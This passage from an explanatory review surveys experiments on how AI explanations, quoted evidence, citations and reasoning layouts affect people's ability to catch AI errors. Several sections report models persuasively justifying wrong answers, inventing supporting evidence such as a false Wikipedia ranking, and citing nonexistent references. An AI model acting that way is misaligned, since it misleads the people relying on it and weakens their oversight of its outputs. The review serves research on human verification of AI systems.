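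| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw the answer alone, because the researchers had chosen questions whose wrong answers sound plausible. Explanations increased acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by just under 5. By the break-even formula, such an explanation raises overall accuracy whenever more than about 30% of the answers are right. If a missed error does ten times the harm of a false alarm, the break-even point rises to about 81%. These figures may make explanations look better than they are, because people already accepted 78% of the wrong answers without one, which left little room for an increase.

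Sources alone lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and, if anything, raised acceptance of right ones. Yet 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. When the answer was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Part of that gap may reflect other differences between the two groups.

Explanations had their largest effect on satisfaction, which they raised to the same level whether the answer was right or wrong. On a seven-point scale, people's rating of how well Theta had justified its answer rose from 2.6 to 5.5 for right answers and from 2.8 to 5.5 for wrong ones. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from about two thirds to 28%, regardless of whether the answer was right.

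Some of this may come from the design of the experiment. Every participant saw answers with and without explanations, and 28 of them wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation. A bare answer can look defective next to a full paragraph. People who only ever see answers without explanations might be less suspicious of them.

### Why a contradiction is a useful signal

Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One accompanied the answer that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, or about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent.

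If two statements contradict each other, at least one is false. An evaluator can establish this from the text alone, with no knowledge of South America, so a contradiction makes checking easier and the error more likely to be found. Treating a contradiction as a sign of a wrong answer also causes few false alarms as long as right answers rarely come with contradictions, and none of the twelve explanations for right answers contained one. But a contradiction doesn't show which statement is false, so the population figures could have been wrong and the answer right.

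A consistent explanation, however, is weak evidence that an answer is right. If half of all answers are wrong and a quarter of the wrong ones come with a contradiction, an answer with a consistent explanation still has a 43% chance of being wrong. Most people accepted the answer even when its explanation refuted it. The evidence on people's reactions is weaker than the experiment's size suggests, because the contradictions arose by chance in three questions, and something else about those questions may have made people doubt the answers.

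### Easy and hard decisions

People who partly know the answer can more easily notice when an explanation doesn't fit. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 people who read short biographies and chose the profession of the person described from five options. An AI suggested a profession, and half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for and against its choice. These highlights aren't written arguments, but the reader still has to notice when they don't fit.

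The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed without the AI's help. With a as the share who chose the most popular profession,

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the choices are spread evenly over the five options. A biography on which 60% agree scores 0.5. Over-reliance was measurable on 14 biographies that the AI got wrong, whose scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.66. On the easy biographies, explanations reduced over-reliance. The benefit disappeared as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies explanations may have increased over-reliance.

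In the maze experiments, explanations helped most on the hard mazes. The two findings are compatible, because a hard maze takes a long time to solve but has one clear solution, which anyone can confirm by following a highlighted path. A hard biography is short, but it is hard because several professions fit, and highlighted words can't resolve that ambiguity. The book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study follow the same pattern. Explanations raised accuracy by about 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong, most of which people easily got right on their own.

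This is a serious limitation for non-experts, who want help with the questions they can't answer themselves. Those are the questions where an explanation of the AI's choice is least likely to expose a mistake.

### When the explanation replaces the check

Reading an explanation takes an evaluator's time and attention away from the thing it explains. Eye tracking in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) showed that when the AI's advice on a rota came with an explanation, people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan. They accepted about as much of the advice as they did without an explanation and were no more confident in their decisions.

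In a larger experiment, the shift came with worse decisions. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 entries to a health innovation contest, producing 3,002 decisions. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the screeners were experts and 156 were not. One group worked alone. A second group saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and a third group saw both the recommendation and the model's written rationale.

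The researchers compared the decisions with those of a four-person expert panel. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that the recommendations alone brought people closer to the panel's view, but adding the rationale removed the gain. People in both groups agreed with the model roughly 75% of the time, compared with 54% for people who never saw its advice. The rationales therefore seem to have changed which recommendations people followed more than how many. People became especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject, so they rejected more entries that the panel wanted to keep. Rejecting an early idea is easy to justify, since a language model can write a coherent case against almost any of them.

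The researchers call it a *productive override* when someone rightly overrules the AI. They conclude that explanations suppress such overrides "by substituting persuasive text for independent verification" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). A "wrong" recommendation here is one that four experts disagreed with, which is a less clear-cut standard than a maze exit. An earlier working paper on the same experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), also gave a more hopeful account, that people who engaged more deeply with the AI overrode it more often. Both accounts can be true if the rationales led fewer people to engage deeply. The earlier paper found similar effects for experts and non-experts, so expertise gave little protection.

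### What makes an explanation convincing

Someone who doesn't work through an explanation can still judge it by how it reads. Kim and colleagues cite research in which people deferred to an AI because of its fluency and superficial signs of expertise. A person who writes clearly about a subject has usually understood it, but language models write as smoothly when they are wrong. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) found that a model asked to justify a wrong answer can make it look correct.

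Psychologists have found that people prefer explanations that are longer, more detailed or seemingly more informative. One participant in Kim and colleagues' preliminary study said that more explanation made an answer easier to rely on. Because developers train chatbots on human preferences, this one probably affects how much chatbots write.

Openly persuasive wording seems to add little. Marusich and colleagues compared neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations of similar length. Reliance was highest with the neutral explanations and lowest with the extremely persuasive ones, which also slowed people's decisions. The exaggerated wording may have put readers on their guard.

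The *illusion of explanatory depth* is the feeling of understanding something better than one does. *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an experiment by Ruth Cohen and colleagues that suggests how an AI's explanation can produce a similar feeling. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which was either a written rationale or a heatmap of the image. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation, even though the explanation didn't make them more accurate.

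Fok and Weld cite evidence that the mere presence of an explanation can increase trust, whatever its quality. Even a "placebo" explanation that contains no information can do this, such as "We recommend this option because our analysis found it to be the most suitable." But trust doesn't always lead people to accept an answer. In the maze experiments, the written paths were too laborious to check, yet they didn't increase over-reliance.

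### Where explanations improved accuracy

Cohen and colleagues also produced some of the best evidence in favour of written explanations. Eighty people, in four groups, answered ten LSAT questions with an AI that was right 60% of the time. According to SmarterArticles, accuracy was 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer, 47.0% with a stated probability, 55.5% with a human expert's explanation, and 72.5% with a language model's explanation, the only condition in which people beat the AI.

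That group also did best when the AI was wrong, finding the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the group that saw probabilities. The overall scores imply that when the AI was right, the first group was correct about 89% of the time and the second about 55%. So the language model's explanations helped people both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, which they could not have done just by persuading people to agree with the AI.

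On visual puzzles, the same kind of explanation seemed to have the opposite effect. People recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors when shown a written explanation and from 37.5% when shown a probability, although with twenty people per group the differences in recovery fell just short of significance. SmarterArticles suggests that the medium matters. A reader can check an argument about an LSAT passage against the passage itself, but has to translate a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes before testing it.

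This fits Fok and Weld's theory but not the way they applied it. They list LSAT explanations among those that do not enable verification, based on Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Whether an explanation can be checked must therefore depend on the text as well as the task. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, a researcher who knew the right answers wrote a short, plausible argument for each wrong option. A language model that has misread a question may explain its reasoning at enough length to reveal the mistake. This is a guess, since the two experiments also differed in their participants. Cohen and colleagues recruited mostly people with a scientific or technical background, through university mailing lists, and paid them for each correct answer. Many of them could probably follow a logical argument closely and had a reason to do so, but participants still failed to correct more than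 half of the AI's errors.

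## Quoted evidence and sources in place of verdicts

An AI's explanation usually mixes claims that an evaluator could check, such as the population of Brazil, with a conclusion that the evaluator can adopt without checking anything. An *evidence-only aid* finds and shows quotations from sources, or passages from a document, but leaves out the AI's reasoning and its *verdict* (its statement that the output is right or wrong). The evaluator decides what the material shows.

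Much of the work of checking an answer is searching for evidence, and non-experts may not know what to search for, so showing them quoted evidence can make a check both quicker and more likely to find an error. It also makes the check harder to skip. Someone who sees "accurate, 95% confidence" can click "accurate" and move on, whereas someone who sees three quotations has to read them or guess. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, connect this to older research on automation, which found that automating the gathering of information often helps people, while automating the decision can leave them less able to notice errors.

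In an example from Jain and colleagues, an AI assesses the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. It quotes figures of 40 mg for an adult's daily requirement and 58.8 mg per 100 g for the content of raw strawberries. Another quotation puts the usual content of fresh strawberries at 5 to 50 mg per 100 g, which is hard to reconcile with the 58.8 mg figure. In its written reasoning, the AI uses only the 58.8 mg figure and concludes with 95% confidence that the claim is accurate. The conclusion is probably right, but readers learn that the content can vary tenfold only if they read the quotations.

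### The Google DeepMind experiments

The assistant that Jain and colleagues tested was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, which they had trained further on fact-checks written by skilled raters. It handles a sentence in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web repeatedly, collecting about five results per query, until it has enough material to judge each claim.
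3. It selects the most relevant quotations, all of them word for word from the search results.
4. It explains how the quotations bear on each claim and labels the claim.
5. It labels the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each of the 1,918 chatbot sentences. They took the most common label as its verdict and the share of usable runs that gave that label as its confidence. The verdict was right for 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for unaided people.

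Because the output always has the same parts, the researchers could show people some parts and hide others. They compared ten conditions, with an average of 72 people in each:

- One group had no aid.
- One saw the search queries and results.
- One saw the search results and the selected quotations.
- Six saw various combinations that included reasoning, verdicts or a confidence figure.
- One saw two complete fact-checks side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

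Everyone could also search the web, and every aid carried warnings that it might mislead.

The main results come from the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. Its verdicts were right for only 60.5% of these, making it less accurate than the people it was supposed to help.

| Shown to people | Correct when the AI's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
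|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results only | no clear change | no clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposed fact-checks | no clear change | no clear change | 64.9% |

One figure caption in the paper gives the unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the statistical appendix gives 67.3%, which matches the average of the results for right and wrong verdicts. The 45% is inferred from the group's overall accuracy and its 86% accuracy when the verdict was right.

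Quotations helped people on sentences where the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm where it was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts helped more when the verdict was right, but lowered accuracy by about 16 points when it was wrong. Verdicts shown with a confidence figure but no reasoning also caused significant over-reliance. A wrong verdict shown alone lowered accuracy, but not significantly.

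The table groups sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right, even for people who never saw the verdict. A wrong verdict can mark a true sentence false or a false one true, so the results show how well people resisted the AI's mistakes but don't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

The evidence for an overall gain from quotations is also weaker than it looks. The gain was the only significant improvement among nine comparisons with the unaided group, with a p-value of .023. If the nine comparisons were independent, at least one would reach a p-value this low by chance almost a fifth of the time. The evidence for a difference between displays with and without verdicts is much stronger, because the over-reliance caused by the fullest displays was far too large to be explained by chance.

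The quotations probably made a check more likely to succeed, or led people to check sentences they would otherwise have judged by intuition. They can't have helped by saving time, because every aid made people slower. Raw search results took people the longest and brought no gain, which suggests that much of the quotations' value came from how they were selected.

Some groups could also earn a bonus worth an hour's pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Unaided people did better with the bonus on sentences the AI had got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%), but their overall accuracy hardly changed. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance among people who saw reasoning and verdicts. A larger bonus did reduce it in the maze experiments, where a careful look was enough to expose an error. Reading a persuasive fact-check more carefully may only expose people to more persuasion.

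### Sending only the doubtful sentences to people

The 280 sentences matter because they are the ones a developer would want people to check. Jain and colleagues kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and used people's majority vote for the rest. If the AI keeps a share s of the sentences, overall accuracy is

A = s × (AI's accuracy on the sentences it keeps) + (1 − s) × (people's accuracy on the others)

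The AI's own verdicts were used for 1,638 of the 1,918 sentences (85.4%), and its overall score implies that about 92.3% of these were right. On the other 280, the majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using their votes for these sentences raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. In a further round, people saw search results and quotations, and their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280. This raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, higher than that of either the AI or people alone.

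Dividing the work this way avoids a problem that Vaccaro and colleagues found across many experiments, in which people usually made a stronger AI's decisions worse. People here never saw the sentences on which the AI was most likely to outperform them, but this also meant they could not correct its confident mistakes. By the figures above, the AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were in the sentences it kept, so overall accuracy would have reached only about 93.5% even if people had judged all 280 doubtful sentences perfectly.

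The method depends on confidence being a good guide to accuracy, as it was for this assistant. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new material. Some of the difference between 89.3% and 91.3% may be due to practice, because the first figure came from the first round, while the second came from a round open to people who had taken part before.

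A later wave of experiments supports that suspicion. By then the same panel had done more fact-checking, in these experiments and for other teams. Their unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences, and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the doubtful 280. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, reduced accuracy on the 280 from 74.1% to 70.0%. Combining the panel's unaided votes on the doubtful sentences with the AI gave 90.3% accuracy, compared with 90.5% when the panel saw quotations. So at least half of the two-point gain that first seemed to come from quotations could have come from experience.

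Practised raters may have learned to find the same sources themselves, leaving the assistant little to add. Weaker raters may also have dropped out. In either case, an aid that helps newcomers may be useless to the same people a few months later, and a verdict they should have ignored can still mislead them. The earlier results are probably the better guide for most chatbot users, who don't spend hours practising how to check sentences.

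### Adding a verdict to the evidence

The idea that people might do better with sources than with an AI's account of them goes back to early studies of ChatGPT. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 crowd workers claims that other people had written to be hard to check, half of them false. Some workers saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, while others saw an explanation by GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than today's, which was given the same paragraphs and judged 78% of the claims correctly.

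| Shown to people | Correct, all claims | Correct when the explanation was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Both | about 77% | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | about 69% | 73% | 56% |

The last two overall figures follow from the split and the explanation's 78% accuracy. The pattern is close to the one Google DeepMind's researchers later found. Paragraphs and explanations gave almost the same average, but people who saw a wrong explanation did worse than people who saw nothing. The one clear advantage of explanations was speed. People took about a minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half minutes with the paragraphs.

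People took slightly longer when shown both the explanation and the paragraphs than when shown the paragraphs alone, so they do seem to have read both. Yet when the explanation was wrong, they were right less often than people who had only the paragraphs (43% against 54%). With 16 people per group, that difference could be chance, and the combination may have been slightly better overall. Still, the result gives little support to the common assumption that sources make a written verdict safe. In the last row of Jain and colleagues' results that includes quotations, people also followed wrong verdicts despite having the quotations in front of them.

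Another way to weaken a verdict is to show the opposite verdict beside it. In both experiments this removed the over-reliance, but also most of the benefit when the AI was right. Si and colleagues found that people often chose the side that sounded more convincing. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins, when he was fifth. Asked to support it, GPT-3.5 repeated the false ranking as if it came from Wikipedia. A model that has to argue for a false claim will often invent evidence like this, which can't happen in a word-for-word quotation. Google DeepMind's version was also twice as long as any other display, and its model hadn't been trained to argue both sides, so these are weak tests of debate as a method.

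### A document, three passages or an explanation

People often check an AI's answer against a document they already have, such as a contract or a scientific article. Irons and colleagues studied this with 162 American adults. Each person read a table of facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers in the table were wrong. The researchers had prompted a language model to write the wrong answers, then edited them to match the style of the right ones.

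One group could open the full article as a PDF. A second saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the AI's answer, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

| | Full document | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
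| Implied detection rate | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Implied acceptance of right answers | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not significant, and people were equally confident in all three groups. But the share of answers that people accepted varied widely, and this makes it possible to work out which mistakes they made. Let R be the share of all answers accepted. With p, a and d as before,

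R = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − d)

Subtracting this from the earlier formula for overall accuracy, A, and solving for the detection rate gives

d = (A − R + 1 − p) / (2(1 − p))

The explanation group caught an estimated (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 41%, of the wrong answers. The same calculation gives 74% for the document group and 81% for the paragraph group. The paper's separate analysis of wrong answers agrees with these estimates. It puts the explanation group 1.18 standard deviations below the document group and 1.78 below the paragraph group, and both differences were highly significant.

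In signal detection terms, the implied rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.0 for the document, 1.9 for the paragraphs and 1.8 for the explanation, so people could tell right answers from wrong ones about equally well in all three groups. The criterion c, which measures bias toward accepting or rejecting, was 0.35, 0.07 and 1.15 respectively. These values are approximate because they come from group averages, but they suggest that the explanation mainly made people more willing to accept answers.

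Which aid is better therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. By the break-even formula, the explanation would give higher overall accuracy than the paragraphs if more than about 74% of the answers were right. If 90% were right, accuracy would be about 8 percentage points higher with the explanation, even though people would still miss three times as many errors as with the paragraphs. If a missed error does ten times the harm of a false alarm, the break-even point rises to about 97%. These estimates hold only if people behave the same way as errors become rarer, which the research on rare targets makes doubtful.

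The explanation was also unusually bad for catching errors. Irons and colleagues had prompted the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", whether the answer was right or wrong. The model sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, and the researchers kept those objections. But participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. An AI that had actually checked the answers would presumably have misled them less. People said they trusted the explanation no more than other groups trusted the document or the paragraphs, but they placed more trust in the AI that had produced the answers.

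The paragraphs seemed to work less well for answers that drew on several parts of an article than for simple facts, such as a location, where the three groups were about equally accurate. One of the more complex answers gave the main finding of a study of the capercaillie, a large grouse: feeding its predators had cut nest predation from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. On such answers, people with paragraphs were less accurate than people with the full article, although the difference fell just short of significance after correction for several comparisons. They also accepted significantly fewer of these answers. When three paragraphs don't contain everything an answer says, a careful reader may well reject a correct answer. The researchers compared simple and complex answers only after the main analysis, so the result needs repeating.

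### Links that people do not open

Most chatbots and AI search engines provide evidence as links. Links are easy to display, but to check one, the evaluator has to open the page, find the relevant part and read it, which few people seem to do.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) uses browsing data that Pew Research Center researchers recorded from 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of Google searches produced an AI Overview, a written summary at the top of the page. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to such pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. Searches that produce a summary differ from those that don't, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the length and form of the query.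 Many of these people were probably looking for something unimportant and had little reason to check.

People don't open many more links when they are asked to check answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, yet they hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. They rated their satisfaction with most of the chatbots above four out of five. The sample is tiny, but the result fits Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which most participants never opened a source.

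Citations can raise trust in an answer even when nobody reads them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to ChatGPT and rated how much they trusted each answer. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations found by searching for the answer, and the rest saw citations taken at random from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, although relevant citations raised trust further. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

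Participants could see a citation's web address by hovering over its number, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or just under 10%. When participants had looked at a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than people trusted an answer without citations. People who looked also tended to trust answers less in general. The experiment can't show whether looking lowered their trust or they looked because they were already suspicious.

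Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, in which they showed Google's AI-written answers to 4,927 people representative of American adults. Reference links made people trust the answers more and made them more willing to share them, and broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones. The effect was larger among people with less education. Ding and colleagues may have found a penalty for bad links because a random address about another topic can look wrong at a glance, whereas a plausible invented link looks like any other until someone clicks on it.

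Both experiments measured trust, not how many errors people catch. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links reduced acceptance of wrong answers, so they do not always make people credulous. But the number of links is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared models instructed to cite their sources. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often (in 84.7% of answers) but ranked third for accuracy (93.7%). GPT-5 ranked second for citations (97.8%) and fifth for accuracy (85.0%).

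The good results for quotations and passages come from people who had the text in front of them or had at least opened it. Irons and colleagues excluded participants who seemed not to use the material, and Jain and colleagues put the quotations on the same screen as the sentence. A small numbered link in place of the quotation is a different aid, and these experiments provide little evidence of how well it would work.

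### Where quoted evidence fails

Someone who reads every quotation can still reach the wrong conclusion if the selection is one-sided. A program can confirm that a quotation appears on a web page, but this doesn't show that the next sentence agrees with it. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the quotations people saw came from a run in which the assistant reached its majority verdict. When that verdict was wrong, the quotations may well have leaned the wrong way too. People did no worse on those sentences than unaided people, which is reassuring, but the assistant's training had rewarded good fact-checks. None of these experiments tested an evidence-only display with quotations chosen to mislead.

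Perhaps more often, the relevant passage is missing. The search system that Si and colleagues used found all the sentences needed to check a claim in 81.5% of cases and none in 7%. People were less accurate when something was missing. Among people who saw both the retrieved paragraphs and a correct explanation but still answered wrongly, 38% of the mistakes came from misinterpreting the evidence and 29% from insufficient evidence.

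The source can also be unreliable. Ouyang and Narechania scored the accuracy, authority, timeliness and other qualities of 1,517 references that nine chatbots gave in July 2025. Average scores ranged from 11.65 out of 20 for Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS to 15.48 for ChatGPT and Claude, and some references did not exist. Even a non-expert who reads the quotation carefully may be unable to recognise a weak journal or a company's marketing page as a specialist would. An evidence-only aid therefore shifts part of the problem from judging the answer to judging the source.

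Some claims can't be settled by any single passage, because a quotation can show that something exists but is poor evidence that nothing else does. One of the false claims in Si and colleagues' experiment was that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. A participant found a couple of tours mentioned in the paragraphs but nothing about eleven, and judged the claim true. To refute it from sources, the participant would have needed a complete list of tours and a reason to believe it was complete. Claims that something never happened, or that a report covers all the important points, are hard to check for the same reason.

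Figures that an AI has calculated need another kind of evidence, because they may not appear in any source. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built an interface that shows the steps behind such a figure. For example, a chatbot might report that 31.3% of an online shop's South African mobile visitors abandoned their purchase between the shopping cart and the checkout. When the reader points at the number, a panel shows which visits the system counted and how it subtracted the 36% of visitors who reached the checkout from the 67.3% who added something to the cart. Someone who can't program can follow this and see that the percentage refers to all of those visitors, including those who never added anything to the cart.

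In one experiment with 90 people, four out of ten statements were wrong, and people who saw these steps gave the wrong statements lower accuracy ratings than did people who saw program code or no support. However, the interface had marked the errors in red, so people may have been following a verdict. In the other experiment, also with 90 people, every statement was right. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average accuracy rating was 0.93 with no support, 2.55 with the steps and 2.44 with program code. The code was almost as convincing as the steps, although 17 of the 30 people who saw it were beginners at programming or had never programmed, so many of them probably could not check it.

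## How the layout of reasoning affects error finding

Quotations can show what a source states, but many answers depend on reasoning, and the evaluator has to check the steps. Most chatbots can show a *reasoning trace*, the step-by-step text that a model produces before or beside its answer. An interface can present the same reasoning as a list of steps, a plan followed by its execution, a series of smaller questions, code-like lines, or a graph of boxes and arrows.

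In an invented problem, an adult's ticket costs £12 and a child's ticket costs half as much. Two adults and three children pay with a £50 note. How much change do they get? The answer is £8, but in each layout below the model has counted two children instead of three.

As plain steps:

1. A child's ticket costs half of £12, which is £6.
2. Two adults cost 2 × £12 = £24.
3. The children cost 2 × £6 = £12.
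4. All the tickets cost £24 + £12 = £36.
5. The change is £50 − £36 = £14.

As a plan and its execution:

- Known quantities: adult price £12, child price £6, 2 adults, 2 children, £50 paid.
- Plan: multiply each price by the number of people, add the results, and subtract the total from £50.
- Execution: 2 × £12 + 2 × £6 = £36, and £50 − £36 = £14.

As subproblems:

1. What does a child's ticket cost? Half of £12 is £6.
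2. What do all the tickets cost, given that a child's ticket costs £6? 2 × £12 + 2 × £6 = £36.
3. What is the change, given that the tickets cost £36? £50 − £36 = £14.

All the arithmetic is right, so the evaluator can find the mistake only by going back to the question. In the plain steps, the wrong number enters once, on its own short line. In the plan, it appears among the known quantities and again in the execution, so someone who spots it may not know which line to call wrong. The subproblems restate the wrong total of £36 as already settled. A program-like version would contain a line such as `children_cost = 2 * child_price`. A graph would have arrows from "2 children" and "£6" to "£12", which would make the suspect number easy to see but take more space.

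### Six layouts of GPT-5's reasoning

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six layouts with 50 university students. The six were the three layouts above, a direct answer with little working, a vote among several separate chains of reasoning, and a general solution template adapted to the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual and logic problems once for each layout, using a different prompt each time. The researchers kept the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 got right in every layout. For nine of these, they planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the reasoning traces. Each student looked for errors in one problem shown in all six layouts, only some of which contained an error.

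| Layout | Noticed an error in a wrong trace | Named the right step | False alarms on right traces | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 of 50 |
| Subproblems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 of 50 |
| Vote among several chains | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 of 50 |
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 of 50 |
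| Plan and execution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 of 50 |
| Adapted template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 of 50 |

The figures for naming the right step leave out students who noticed an error but couldn't say where it was. Five students saw no difference in usefulness between the layouts.

Students noticed errors in 92% to 96% of the wrong traces, whatever the layout. They saw the same problem six times and could compare the versions, which probably made it easy to tell that something was wrong. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a layout helps someone who sees only one version.

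The layouts differed much more in how well students located the error. A gap as wide as the one between plain steps and plans would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if layout made no difference, although this is one of fifteen possible comparisons. Students did almost as well with subproblems as with plain steps, so structure alone did not make errors harder to locate. Plans and templates both put a general description before the working, which may make it unclear which of the two contains the error. Of the 12 students who found the right step in a plan, none correctly identified the type of error, compared with 10 of 21 for plain steps.

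The evidence on false alarms is weak, since plain steps had only three fewer than either plans or subproblems. The preference for plans over plain steps also rests on only two votes. The students' opinions of subproblems are more informative. Sixteen chose this layout as the most helpful for evaluating a solution critically, more than any other, and 13 thought it made errors easiest to locate, but it had the highest rate of false alarms.

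Two features of the study's design make the layouts hard to compare. GPT-5 wrote a new solution for each layout, so the traces also differed in wording, length and detail. On the factual problems, Lim and colleagues planted errors only in the subproblem and template layouts, because these allowed clean edits. Students therefore weren't looking for the same errors in every layout.

### An interactive graph

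In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared four formats for presenting reasoning and found that plain text worked worst for finding errors. They gave 125 undergraduates four- to seven-step solutions to school arithmetic problems. Each student judged ten solutions in one of the formats and named the faulty step in any they thought wrong.

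| Format | Correct judgements | Named the right step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive program-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students were significantly more accurate with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the three. Students were fastest with the graph, though no two formats differed significantly in time. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for accuracy, for naming the right step and for time, which is probably a mistake in at least two of the three cases.

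The interactive formats had four features in common, with one exception:

- A split screen kept the question on the left and the solution on the right, so that students could compare them without scrolling. In the ticket problem, "three children" would stay in view beside the step that uses two.
- A summary under the question listed the important quantities and their values. It gave students something to check each step against, though an error in the summary itself could mislead them.
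- Each quantity had its own colour in the question, the summary and the solution (a form of highlighting), which made it easier to follow through the steps.
- The text and graph formats showed one step at a time, with buttons for going forwards and back. The program-like format had playback buttons too, but didn't hide the later lines.

In the graph, boxes held the given numbers, intermediate results and final answer, and arrows showed the operations that connected them.

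Students who used the graph liked the step-by-step display best, and 97% of them rated it neutral or better, compared with 82% for interactive text and 57% for program-like lines. These ratings don't show which feature helped people find errors, and the researchers never tested a version with one feature removed. The gain from plain to interactive text was 7.1 percentage points, and the graph added another 5 points, which was not a significant difference. The features that all the interactive formats shared may therefore have mattered more than the graph.

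The experiment provides very little evidence about false alarms. Each student saw nine wrong solutions and one right one, drawn from a pool of 450 wrong and 50 right. A student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that they wanted to cover nine types of error without tiring the students.

The averages do put limits on the detection rate. With only one solution in ten right, overall accuracy is

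A = 0.1·a + 0.9·d

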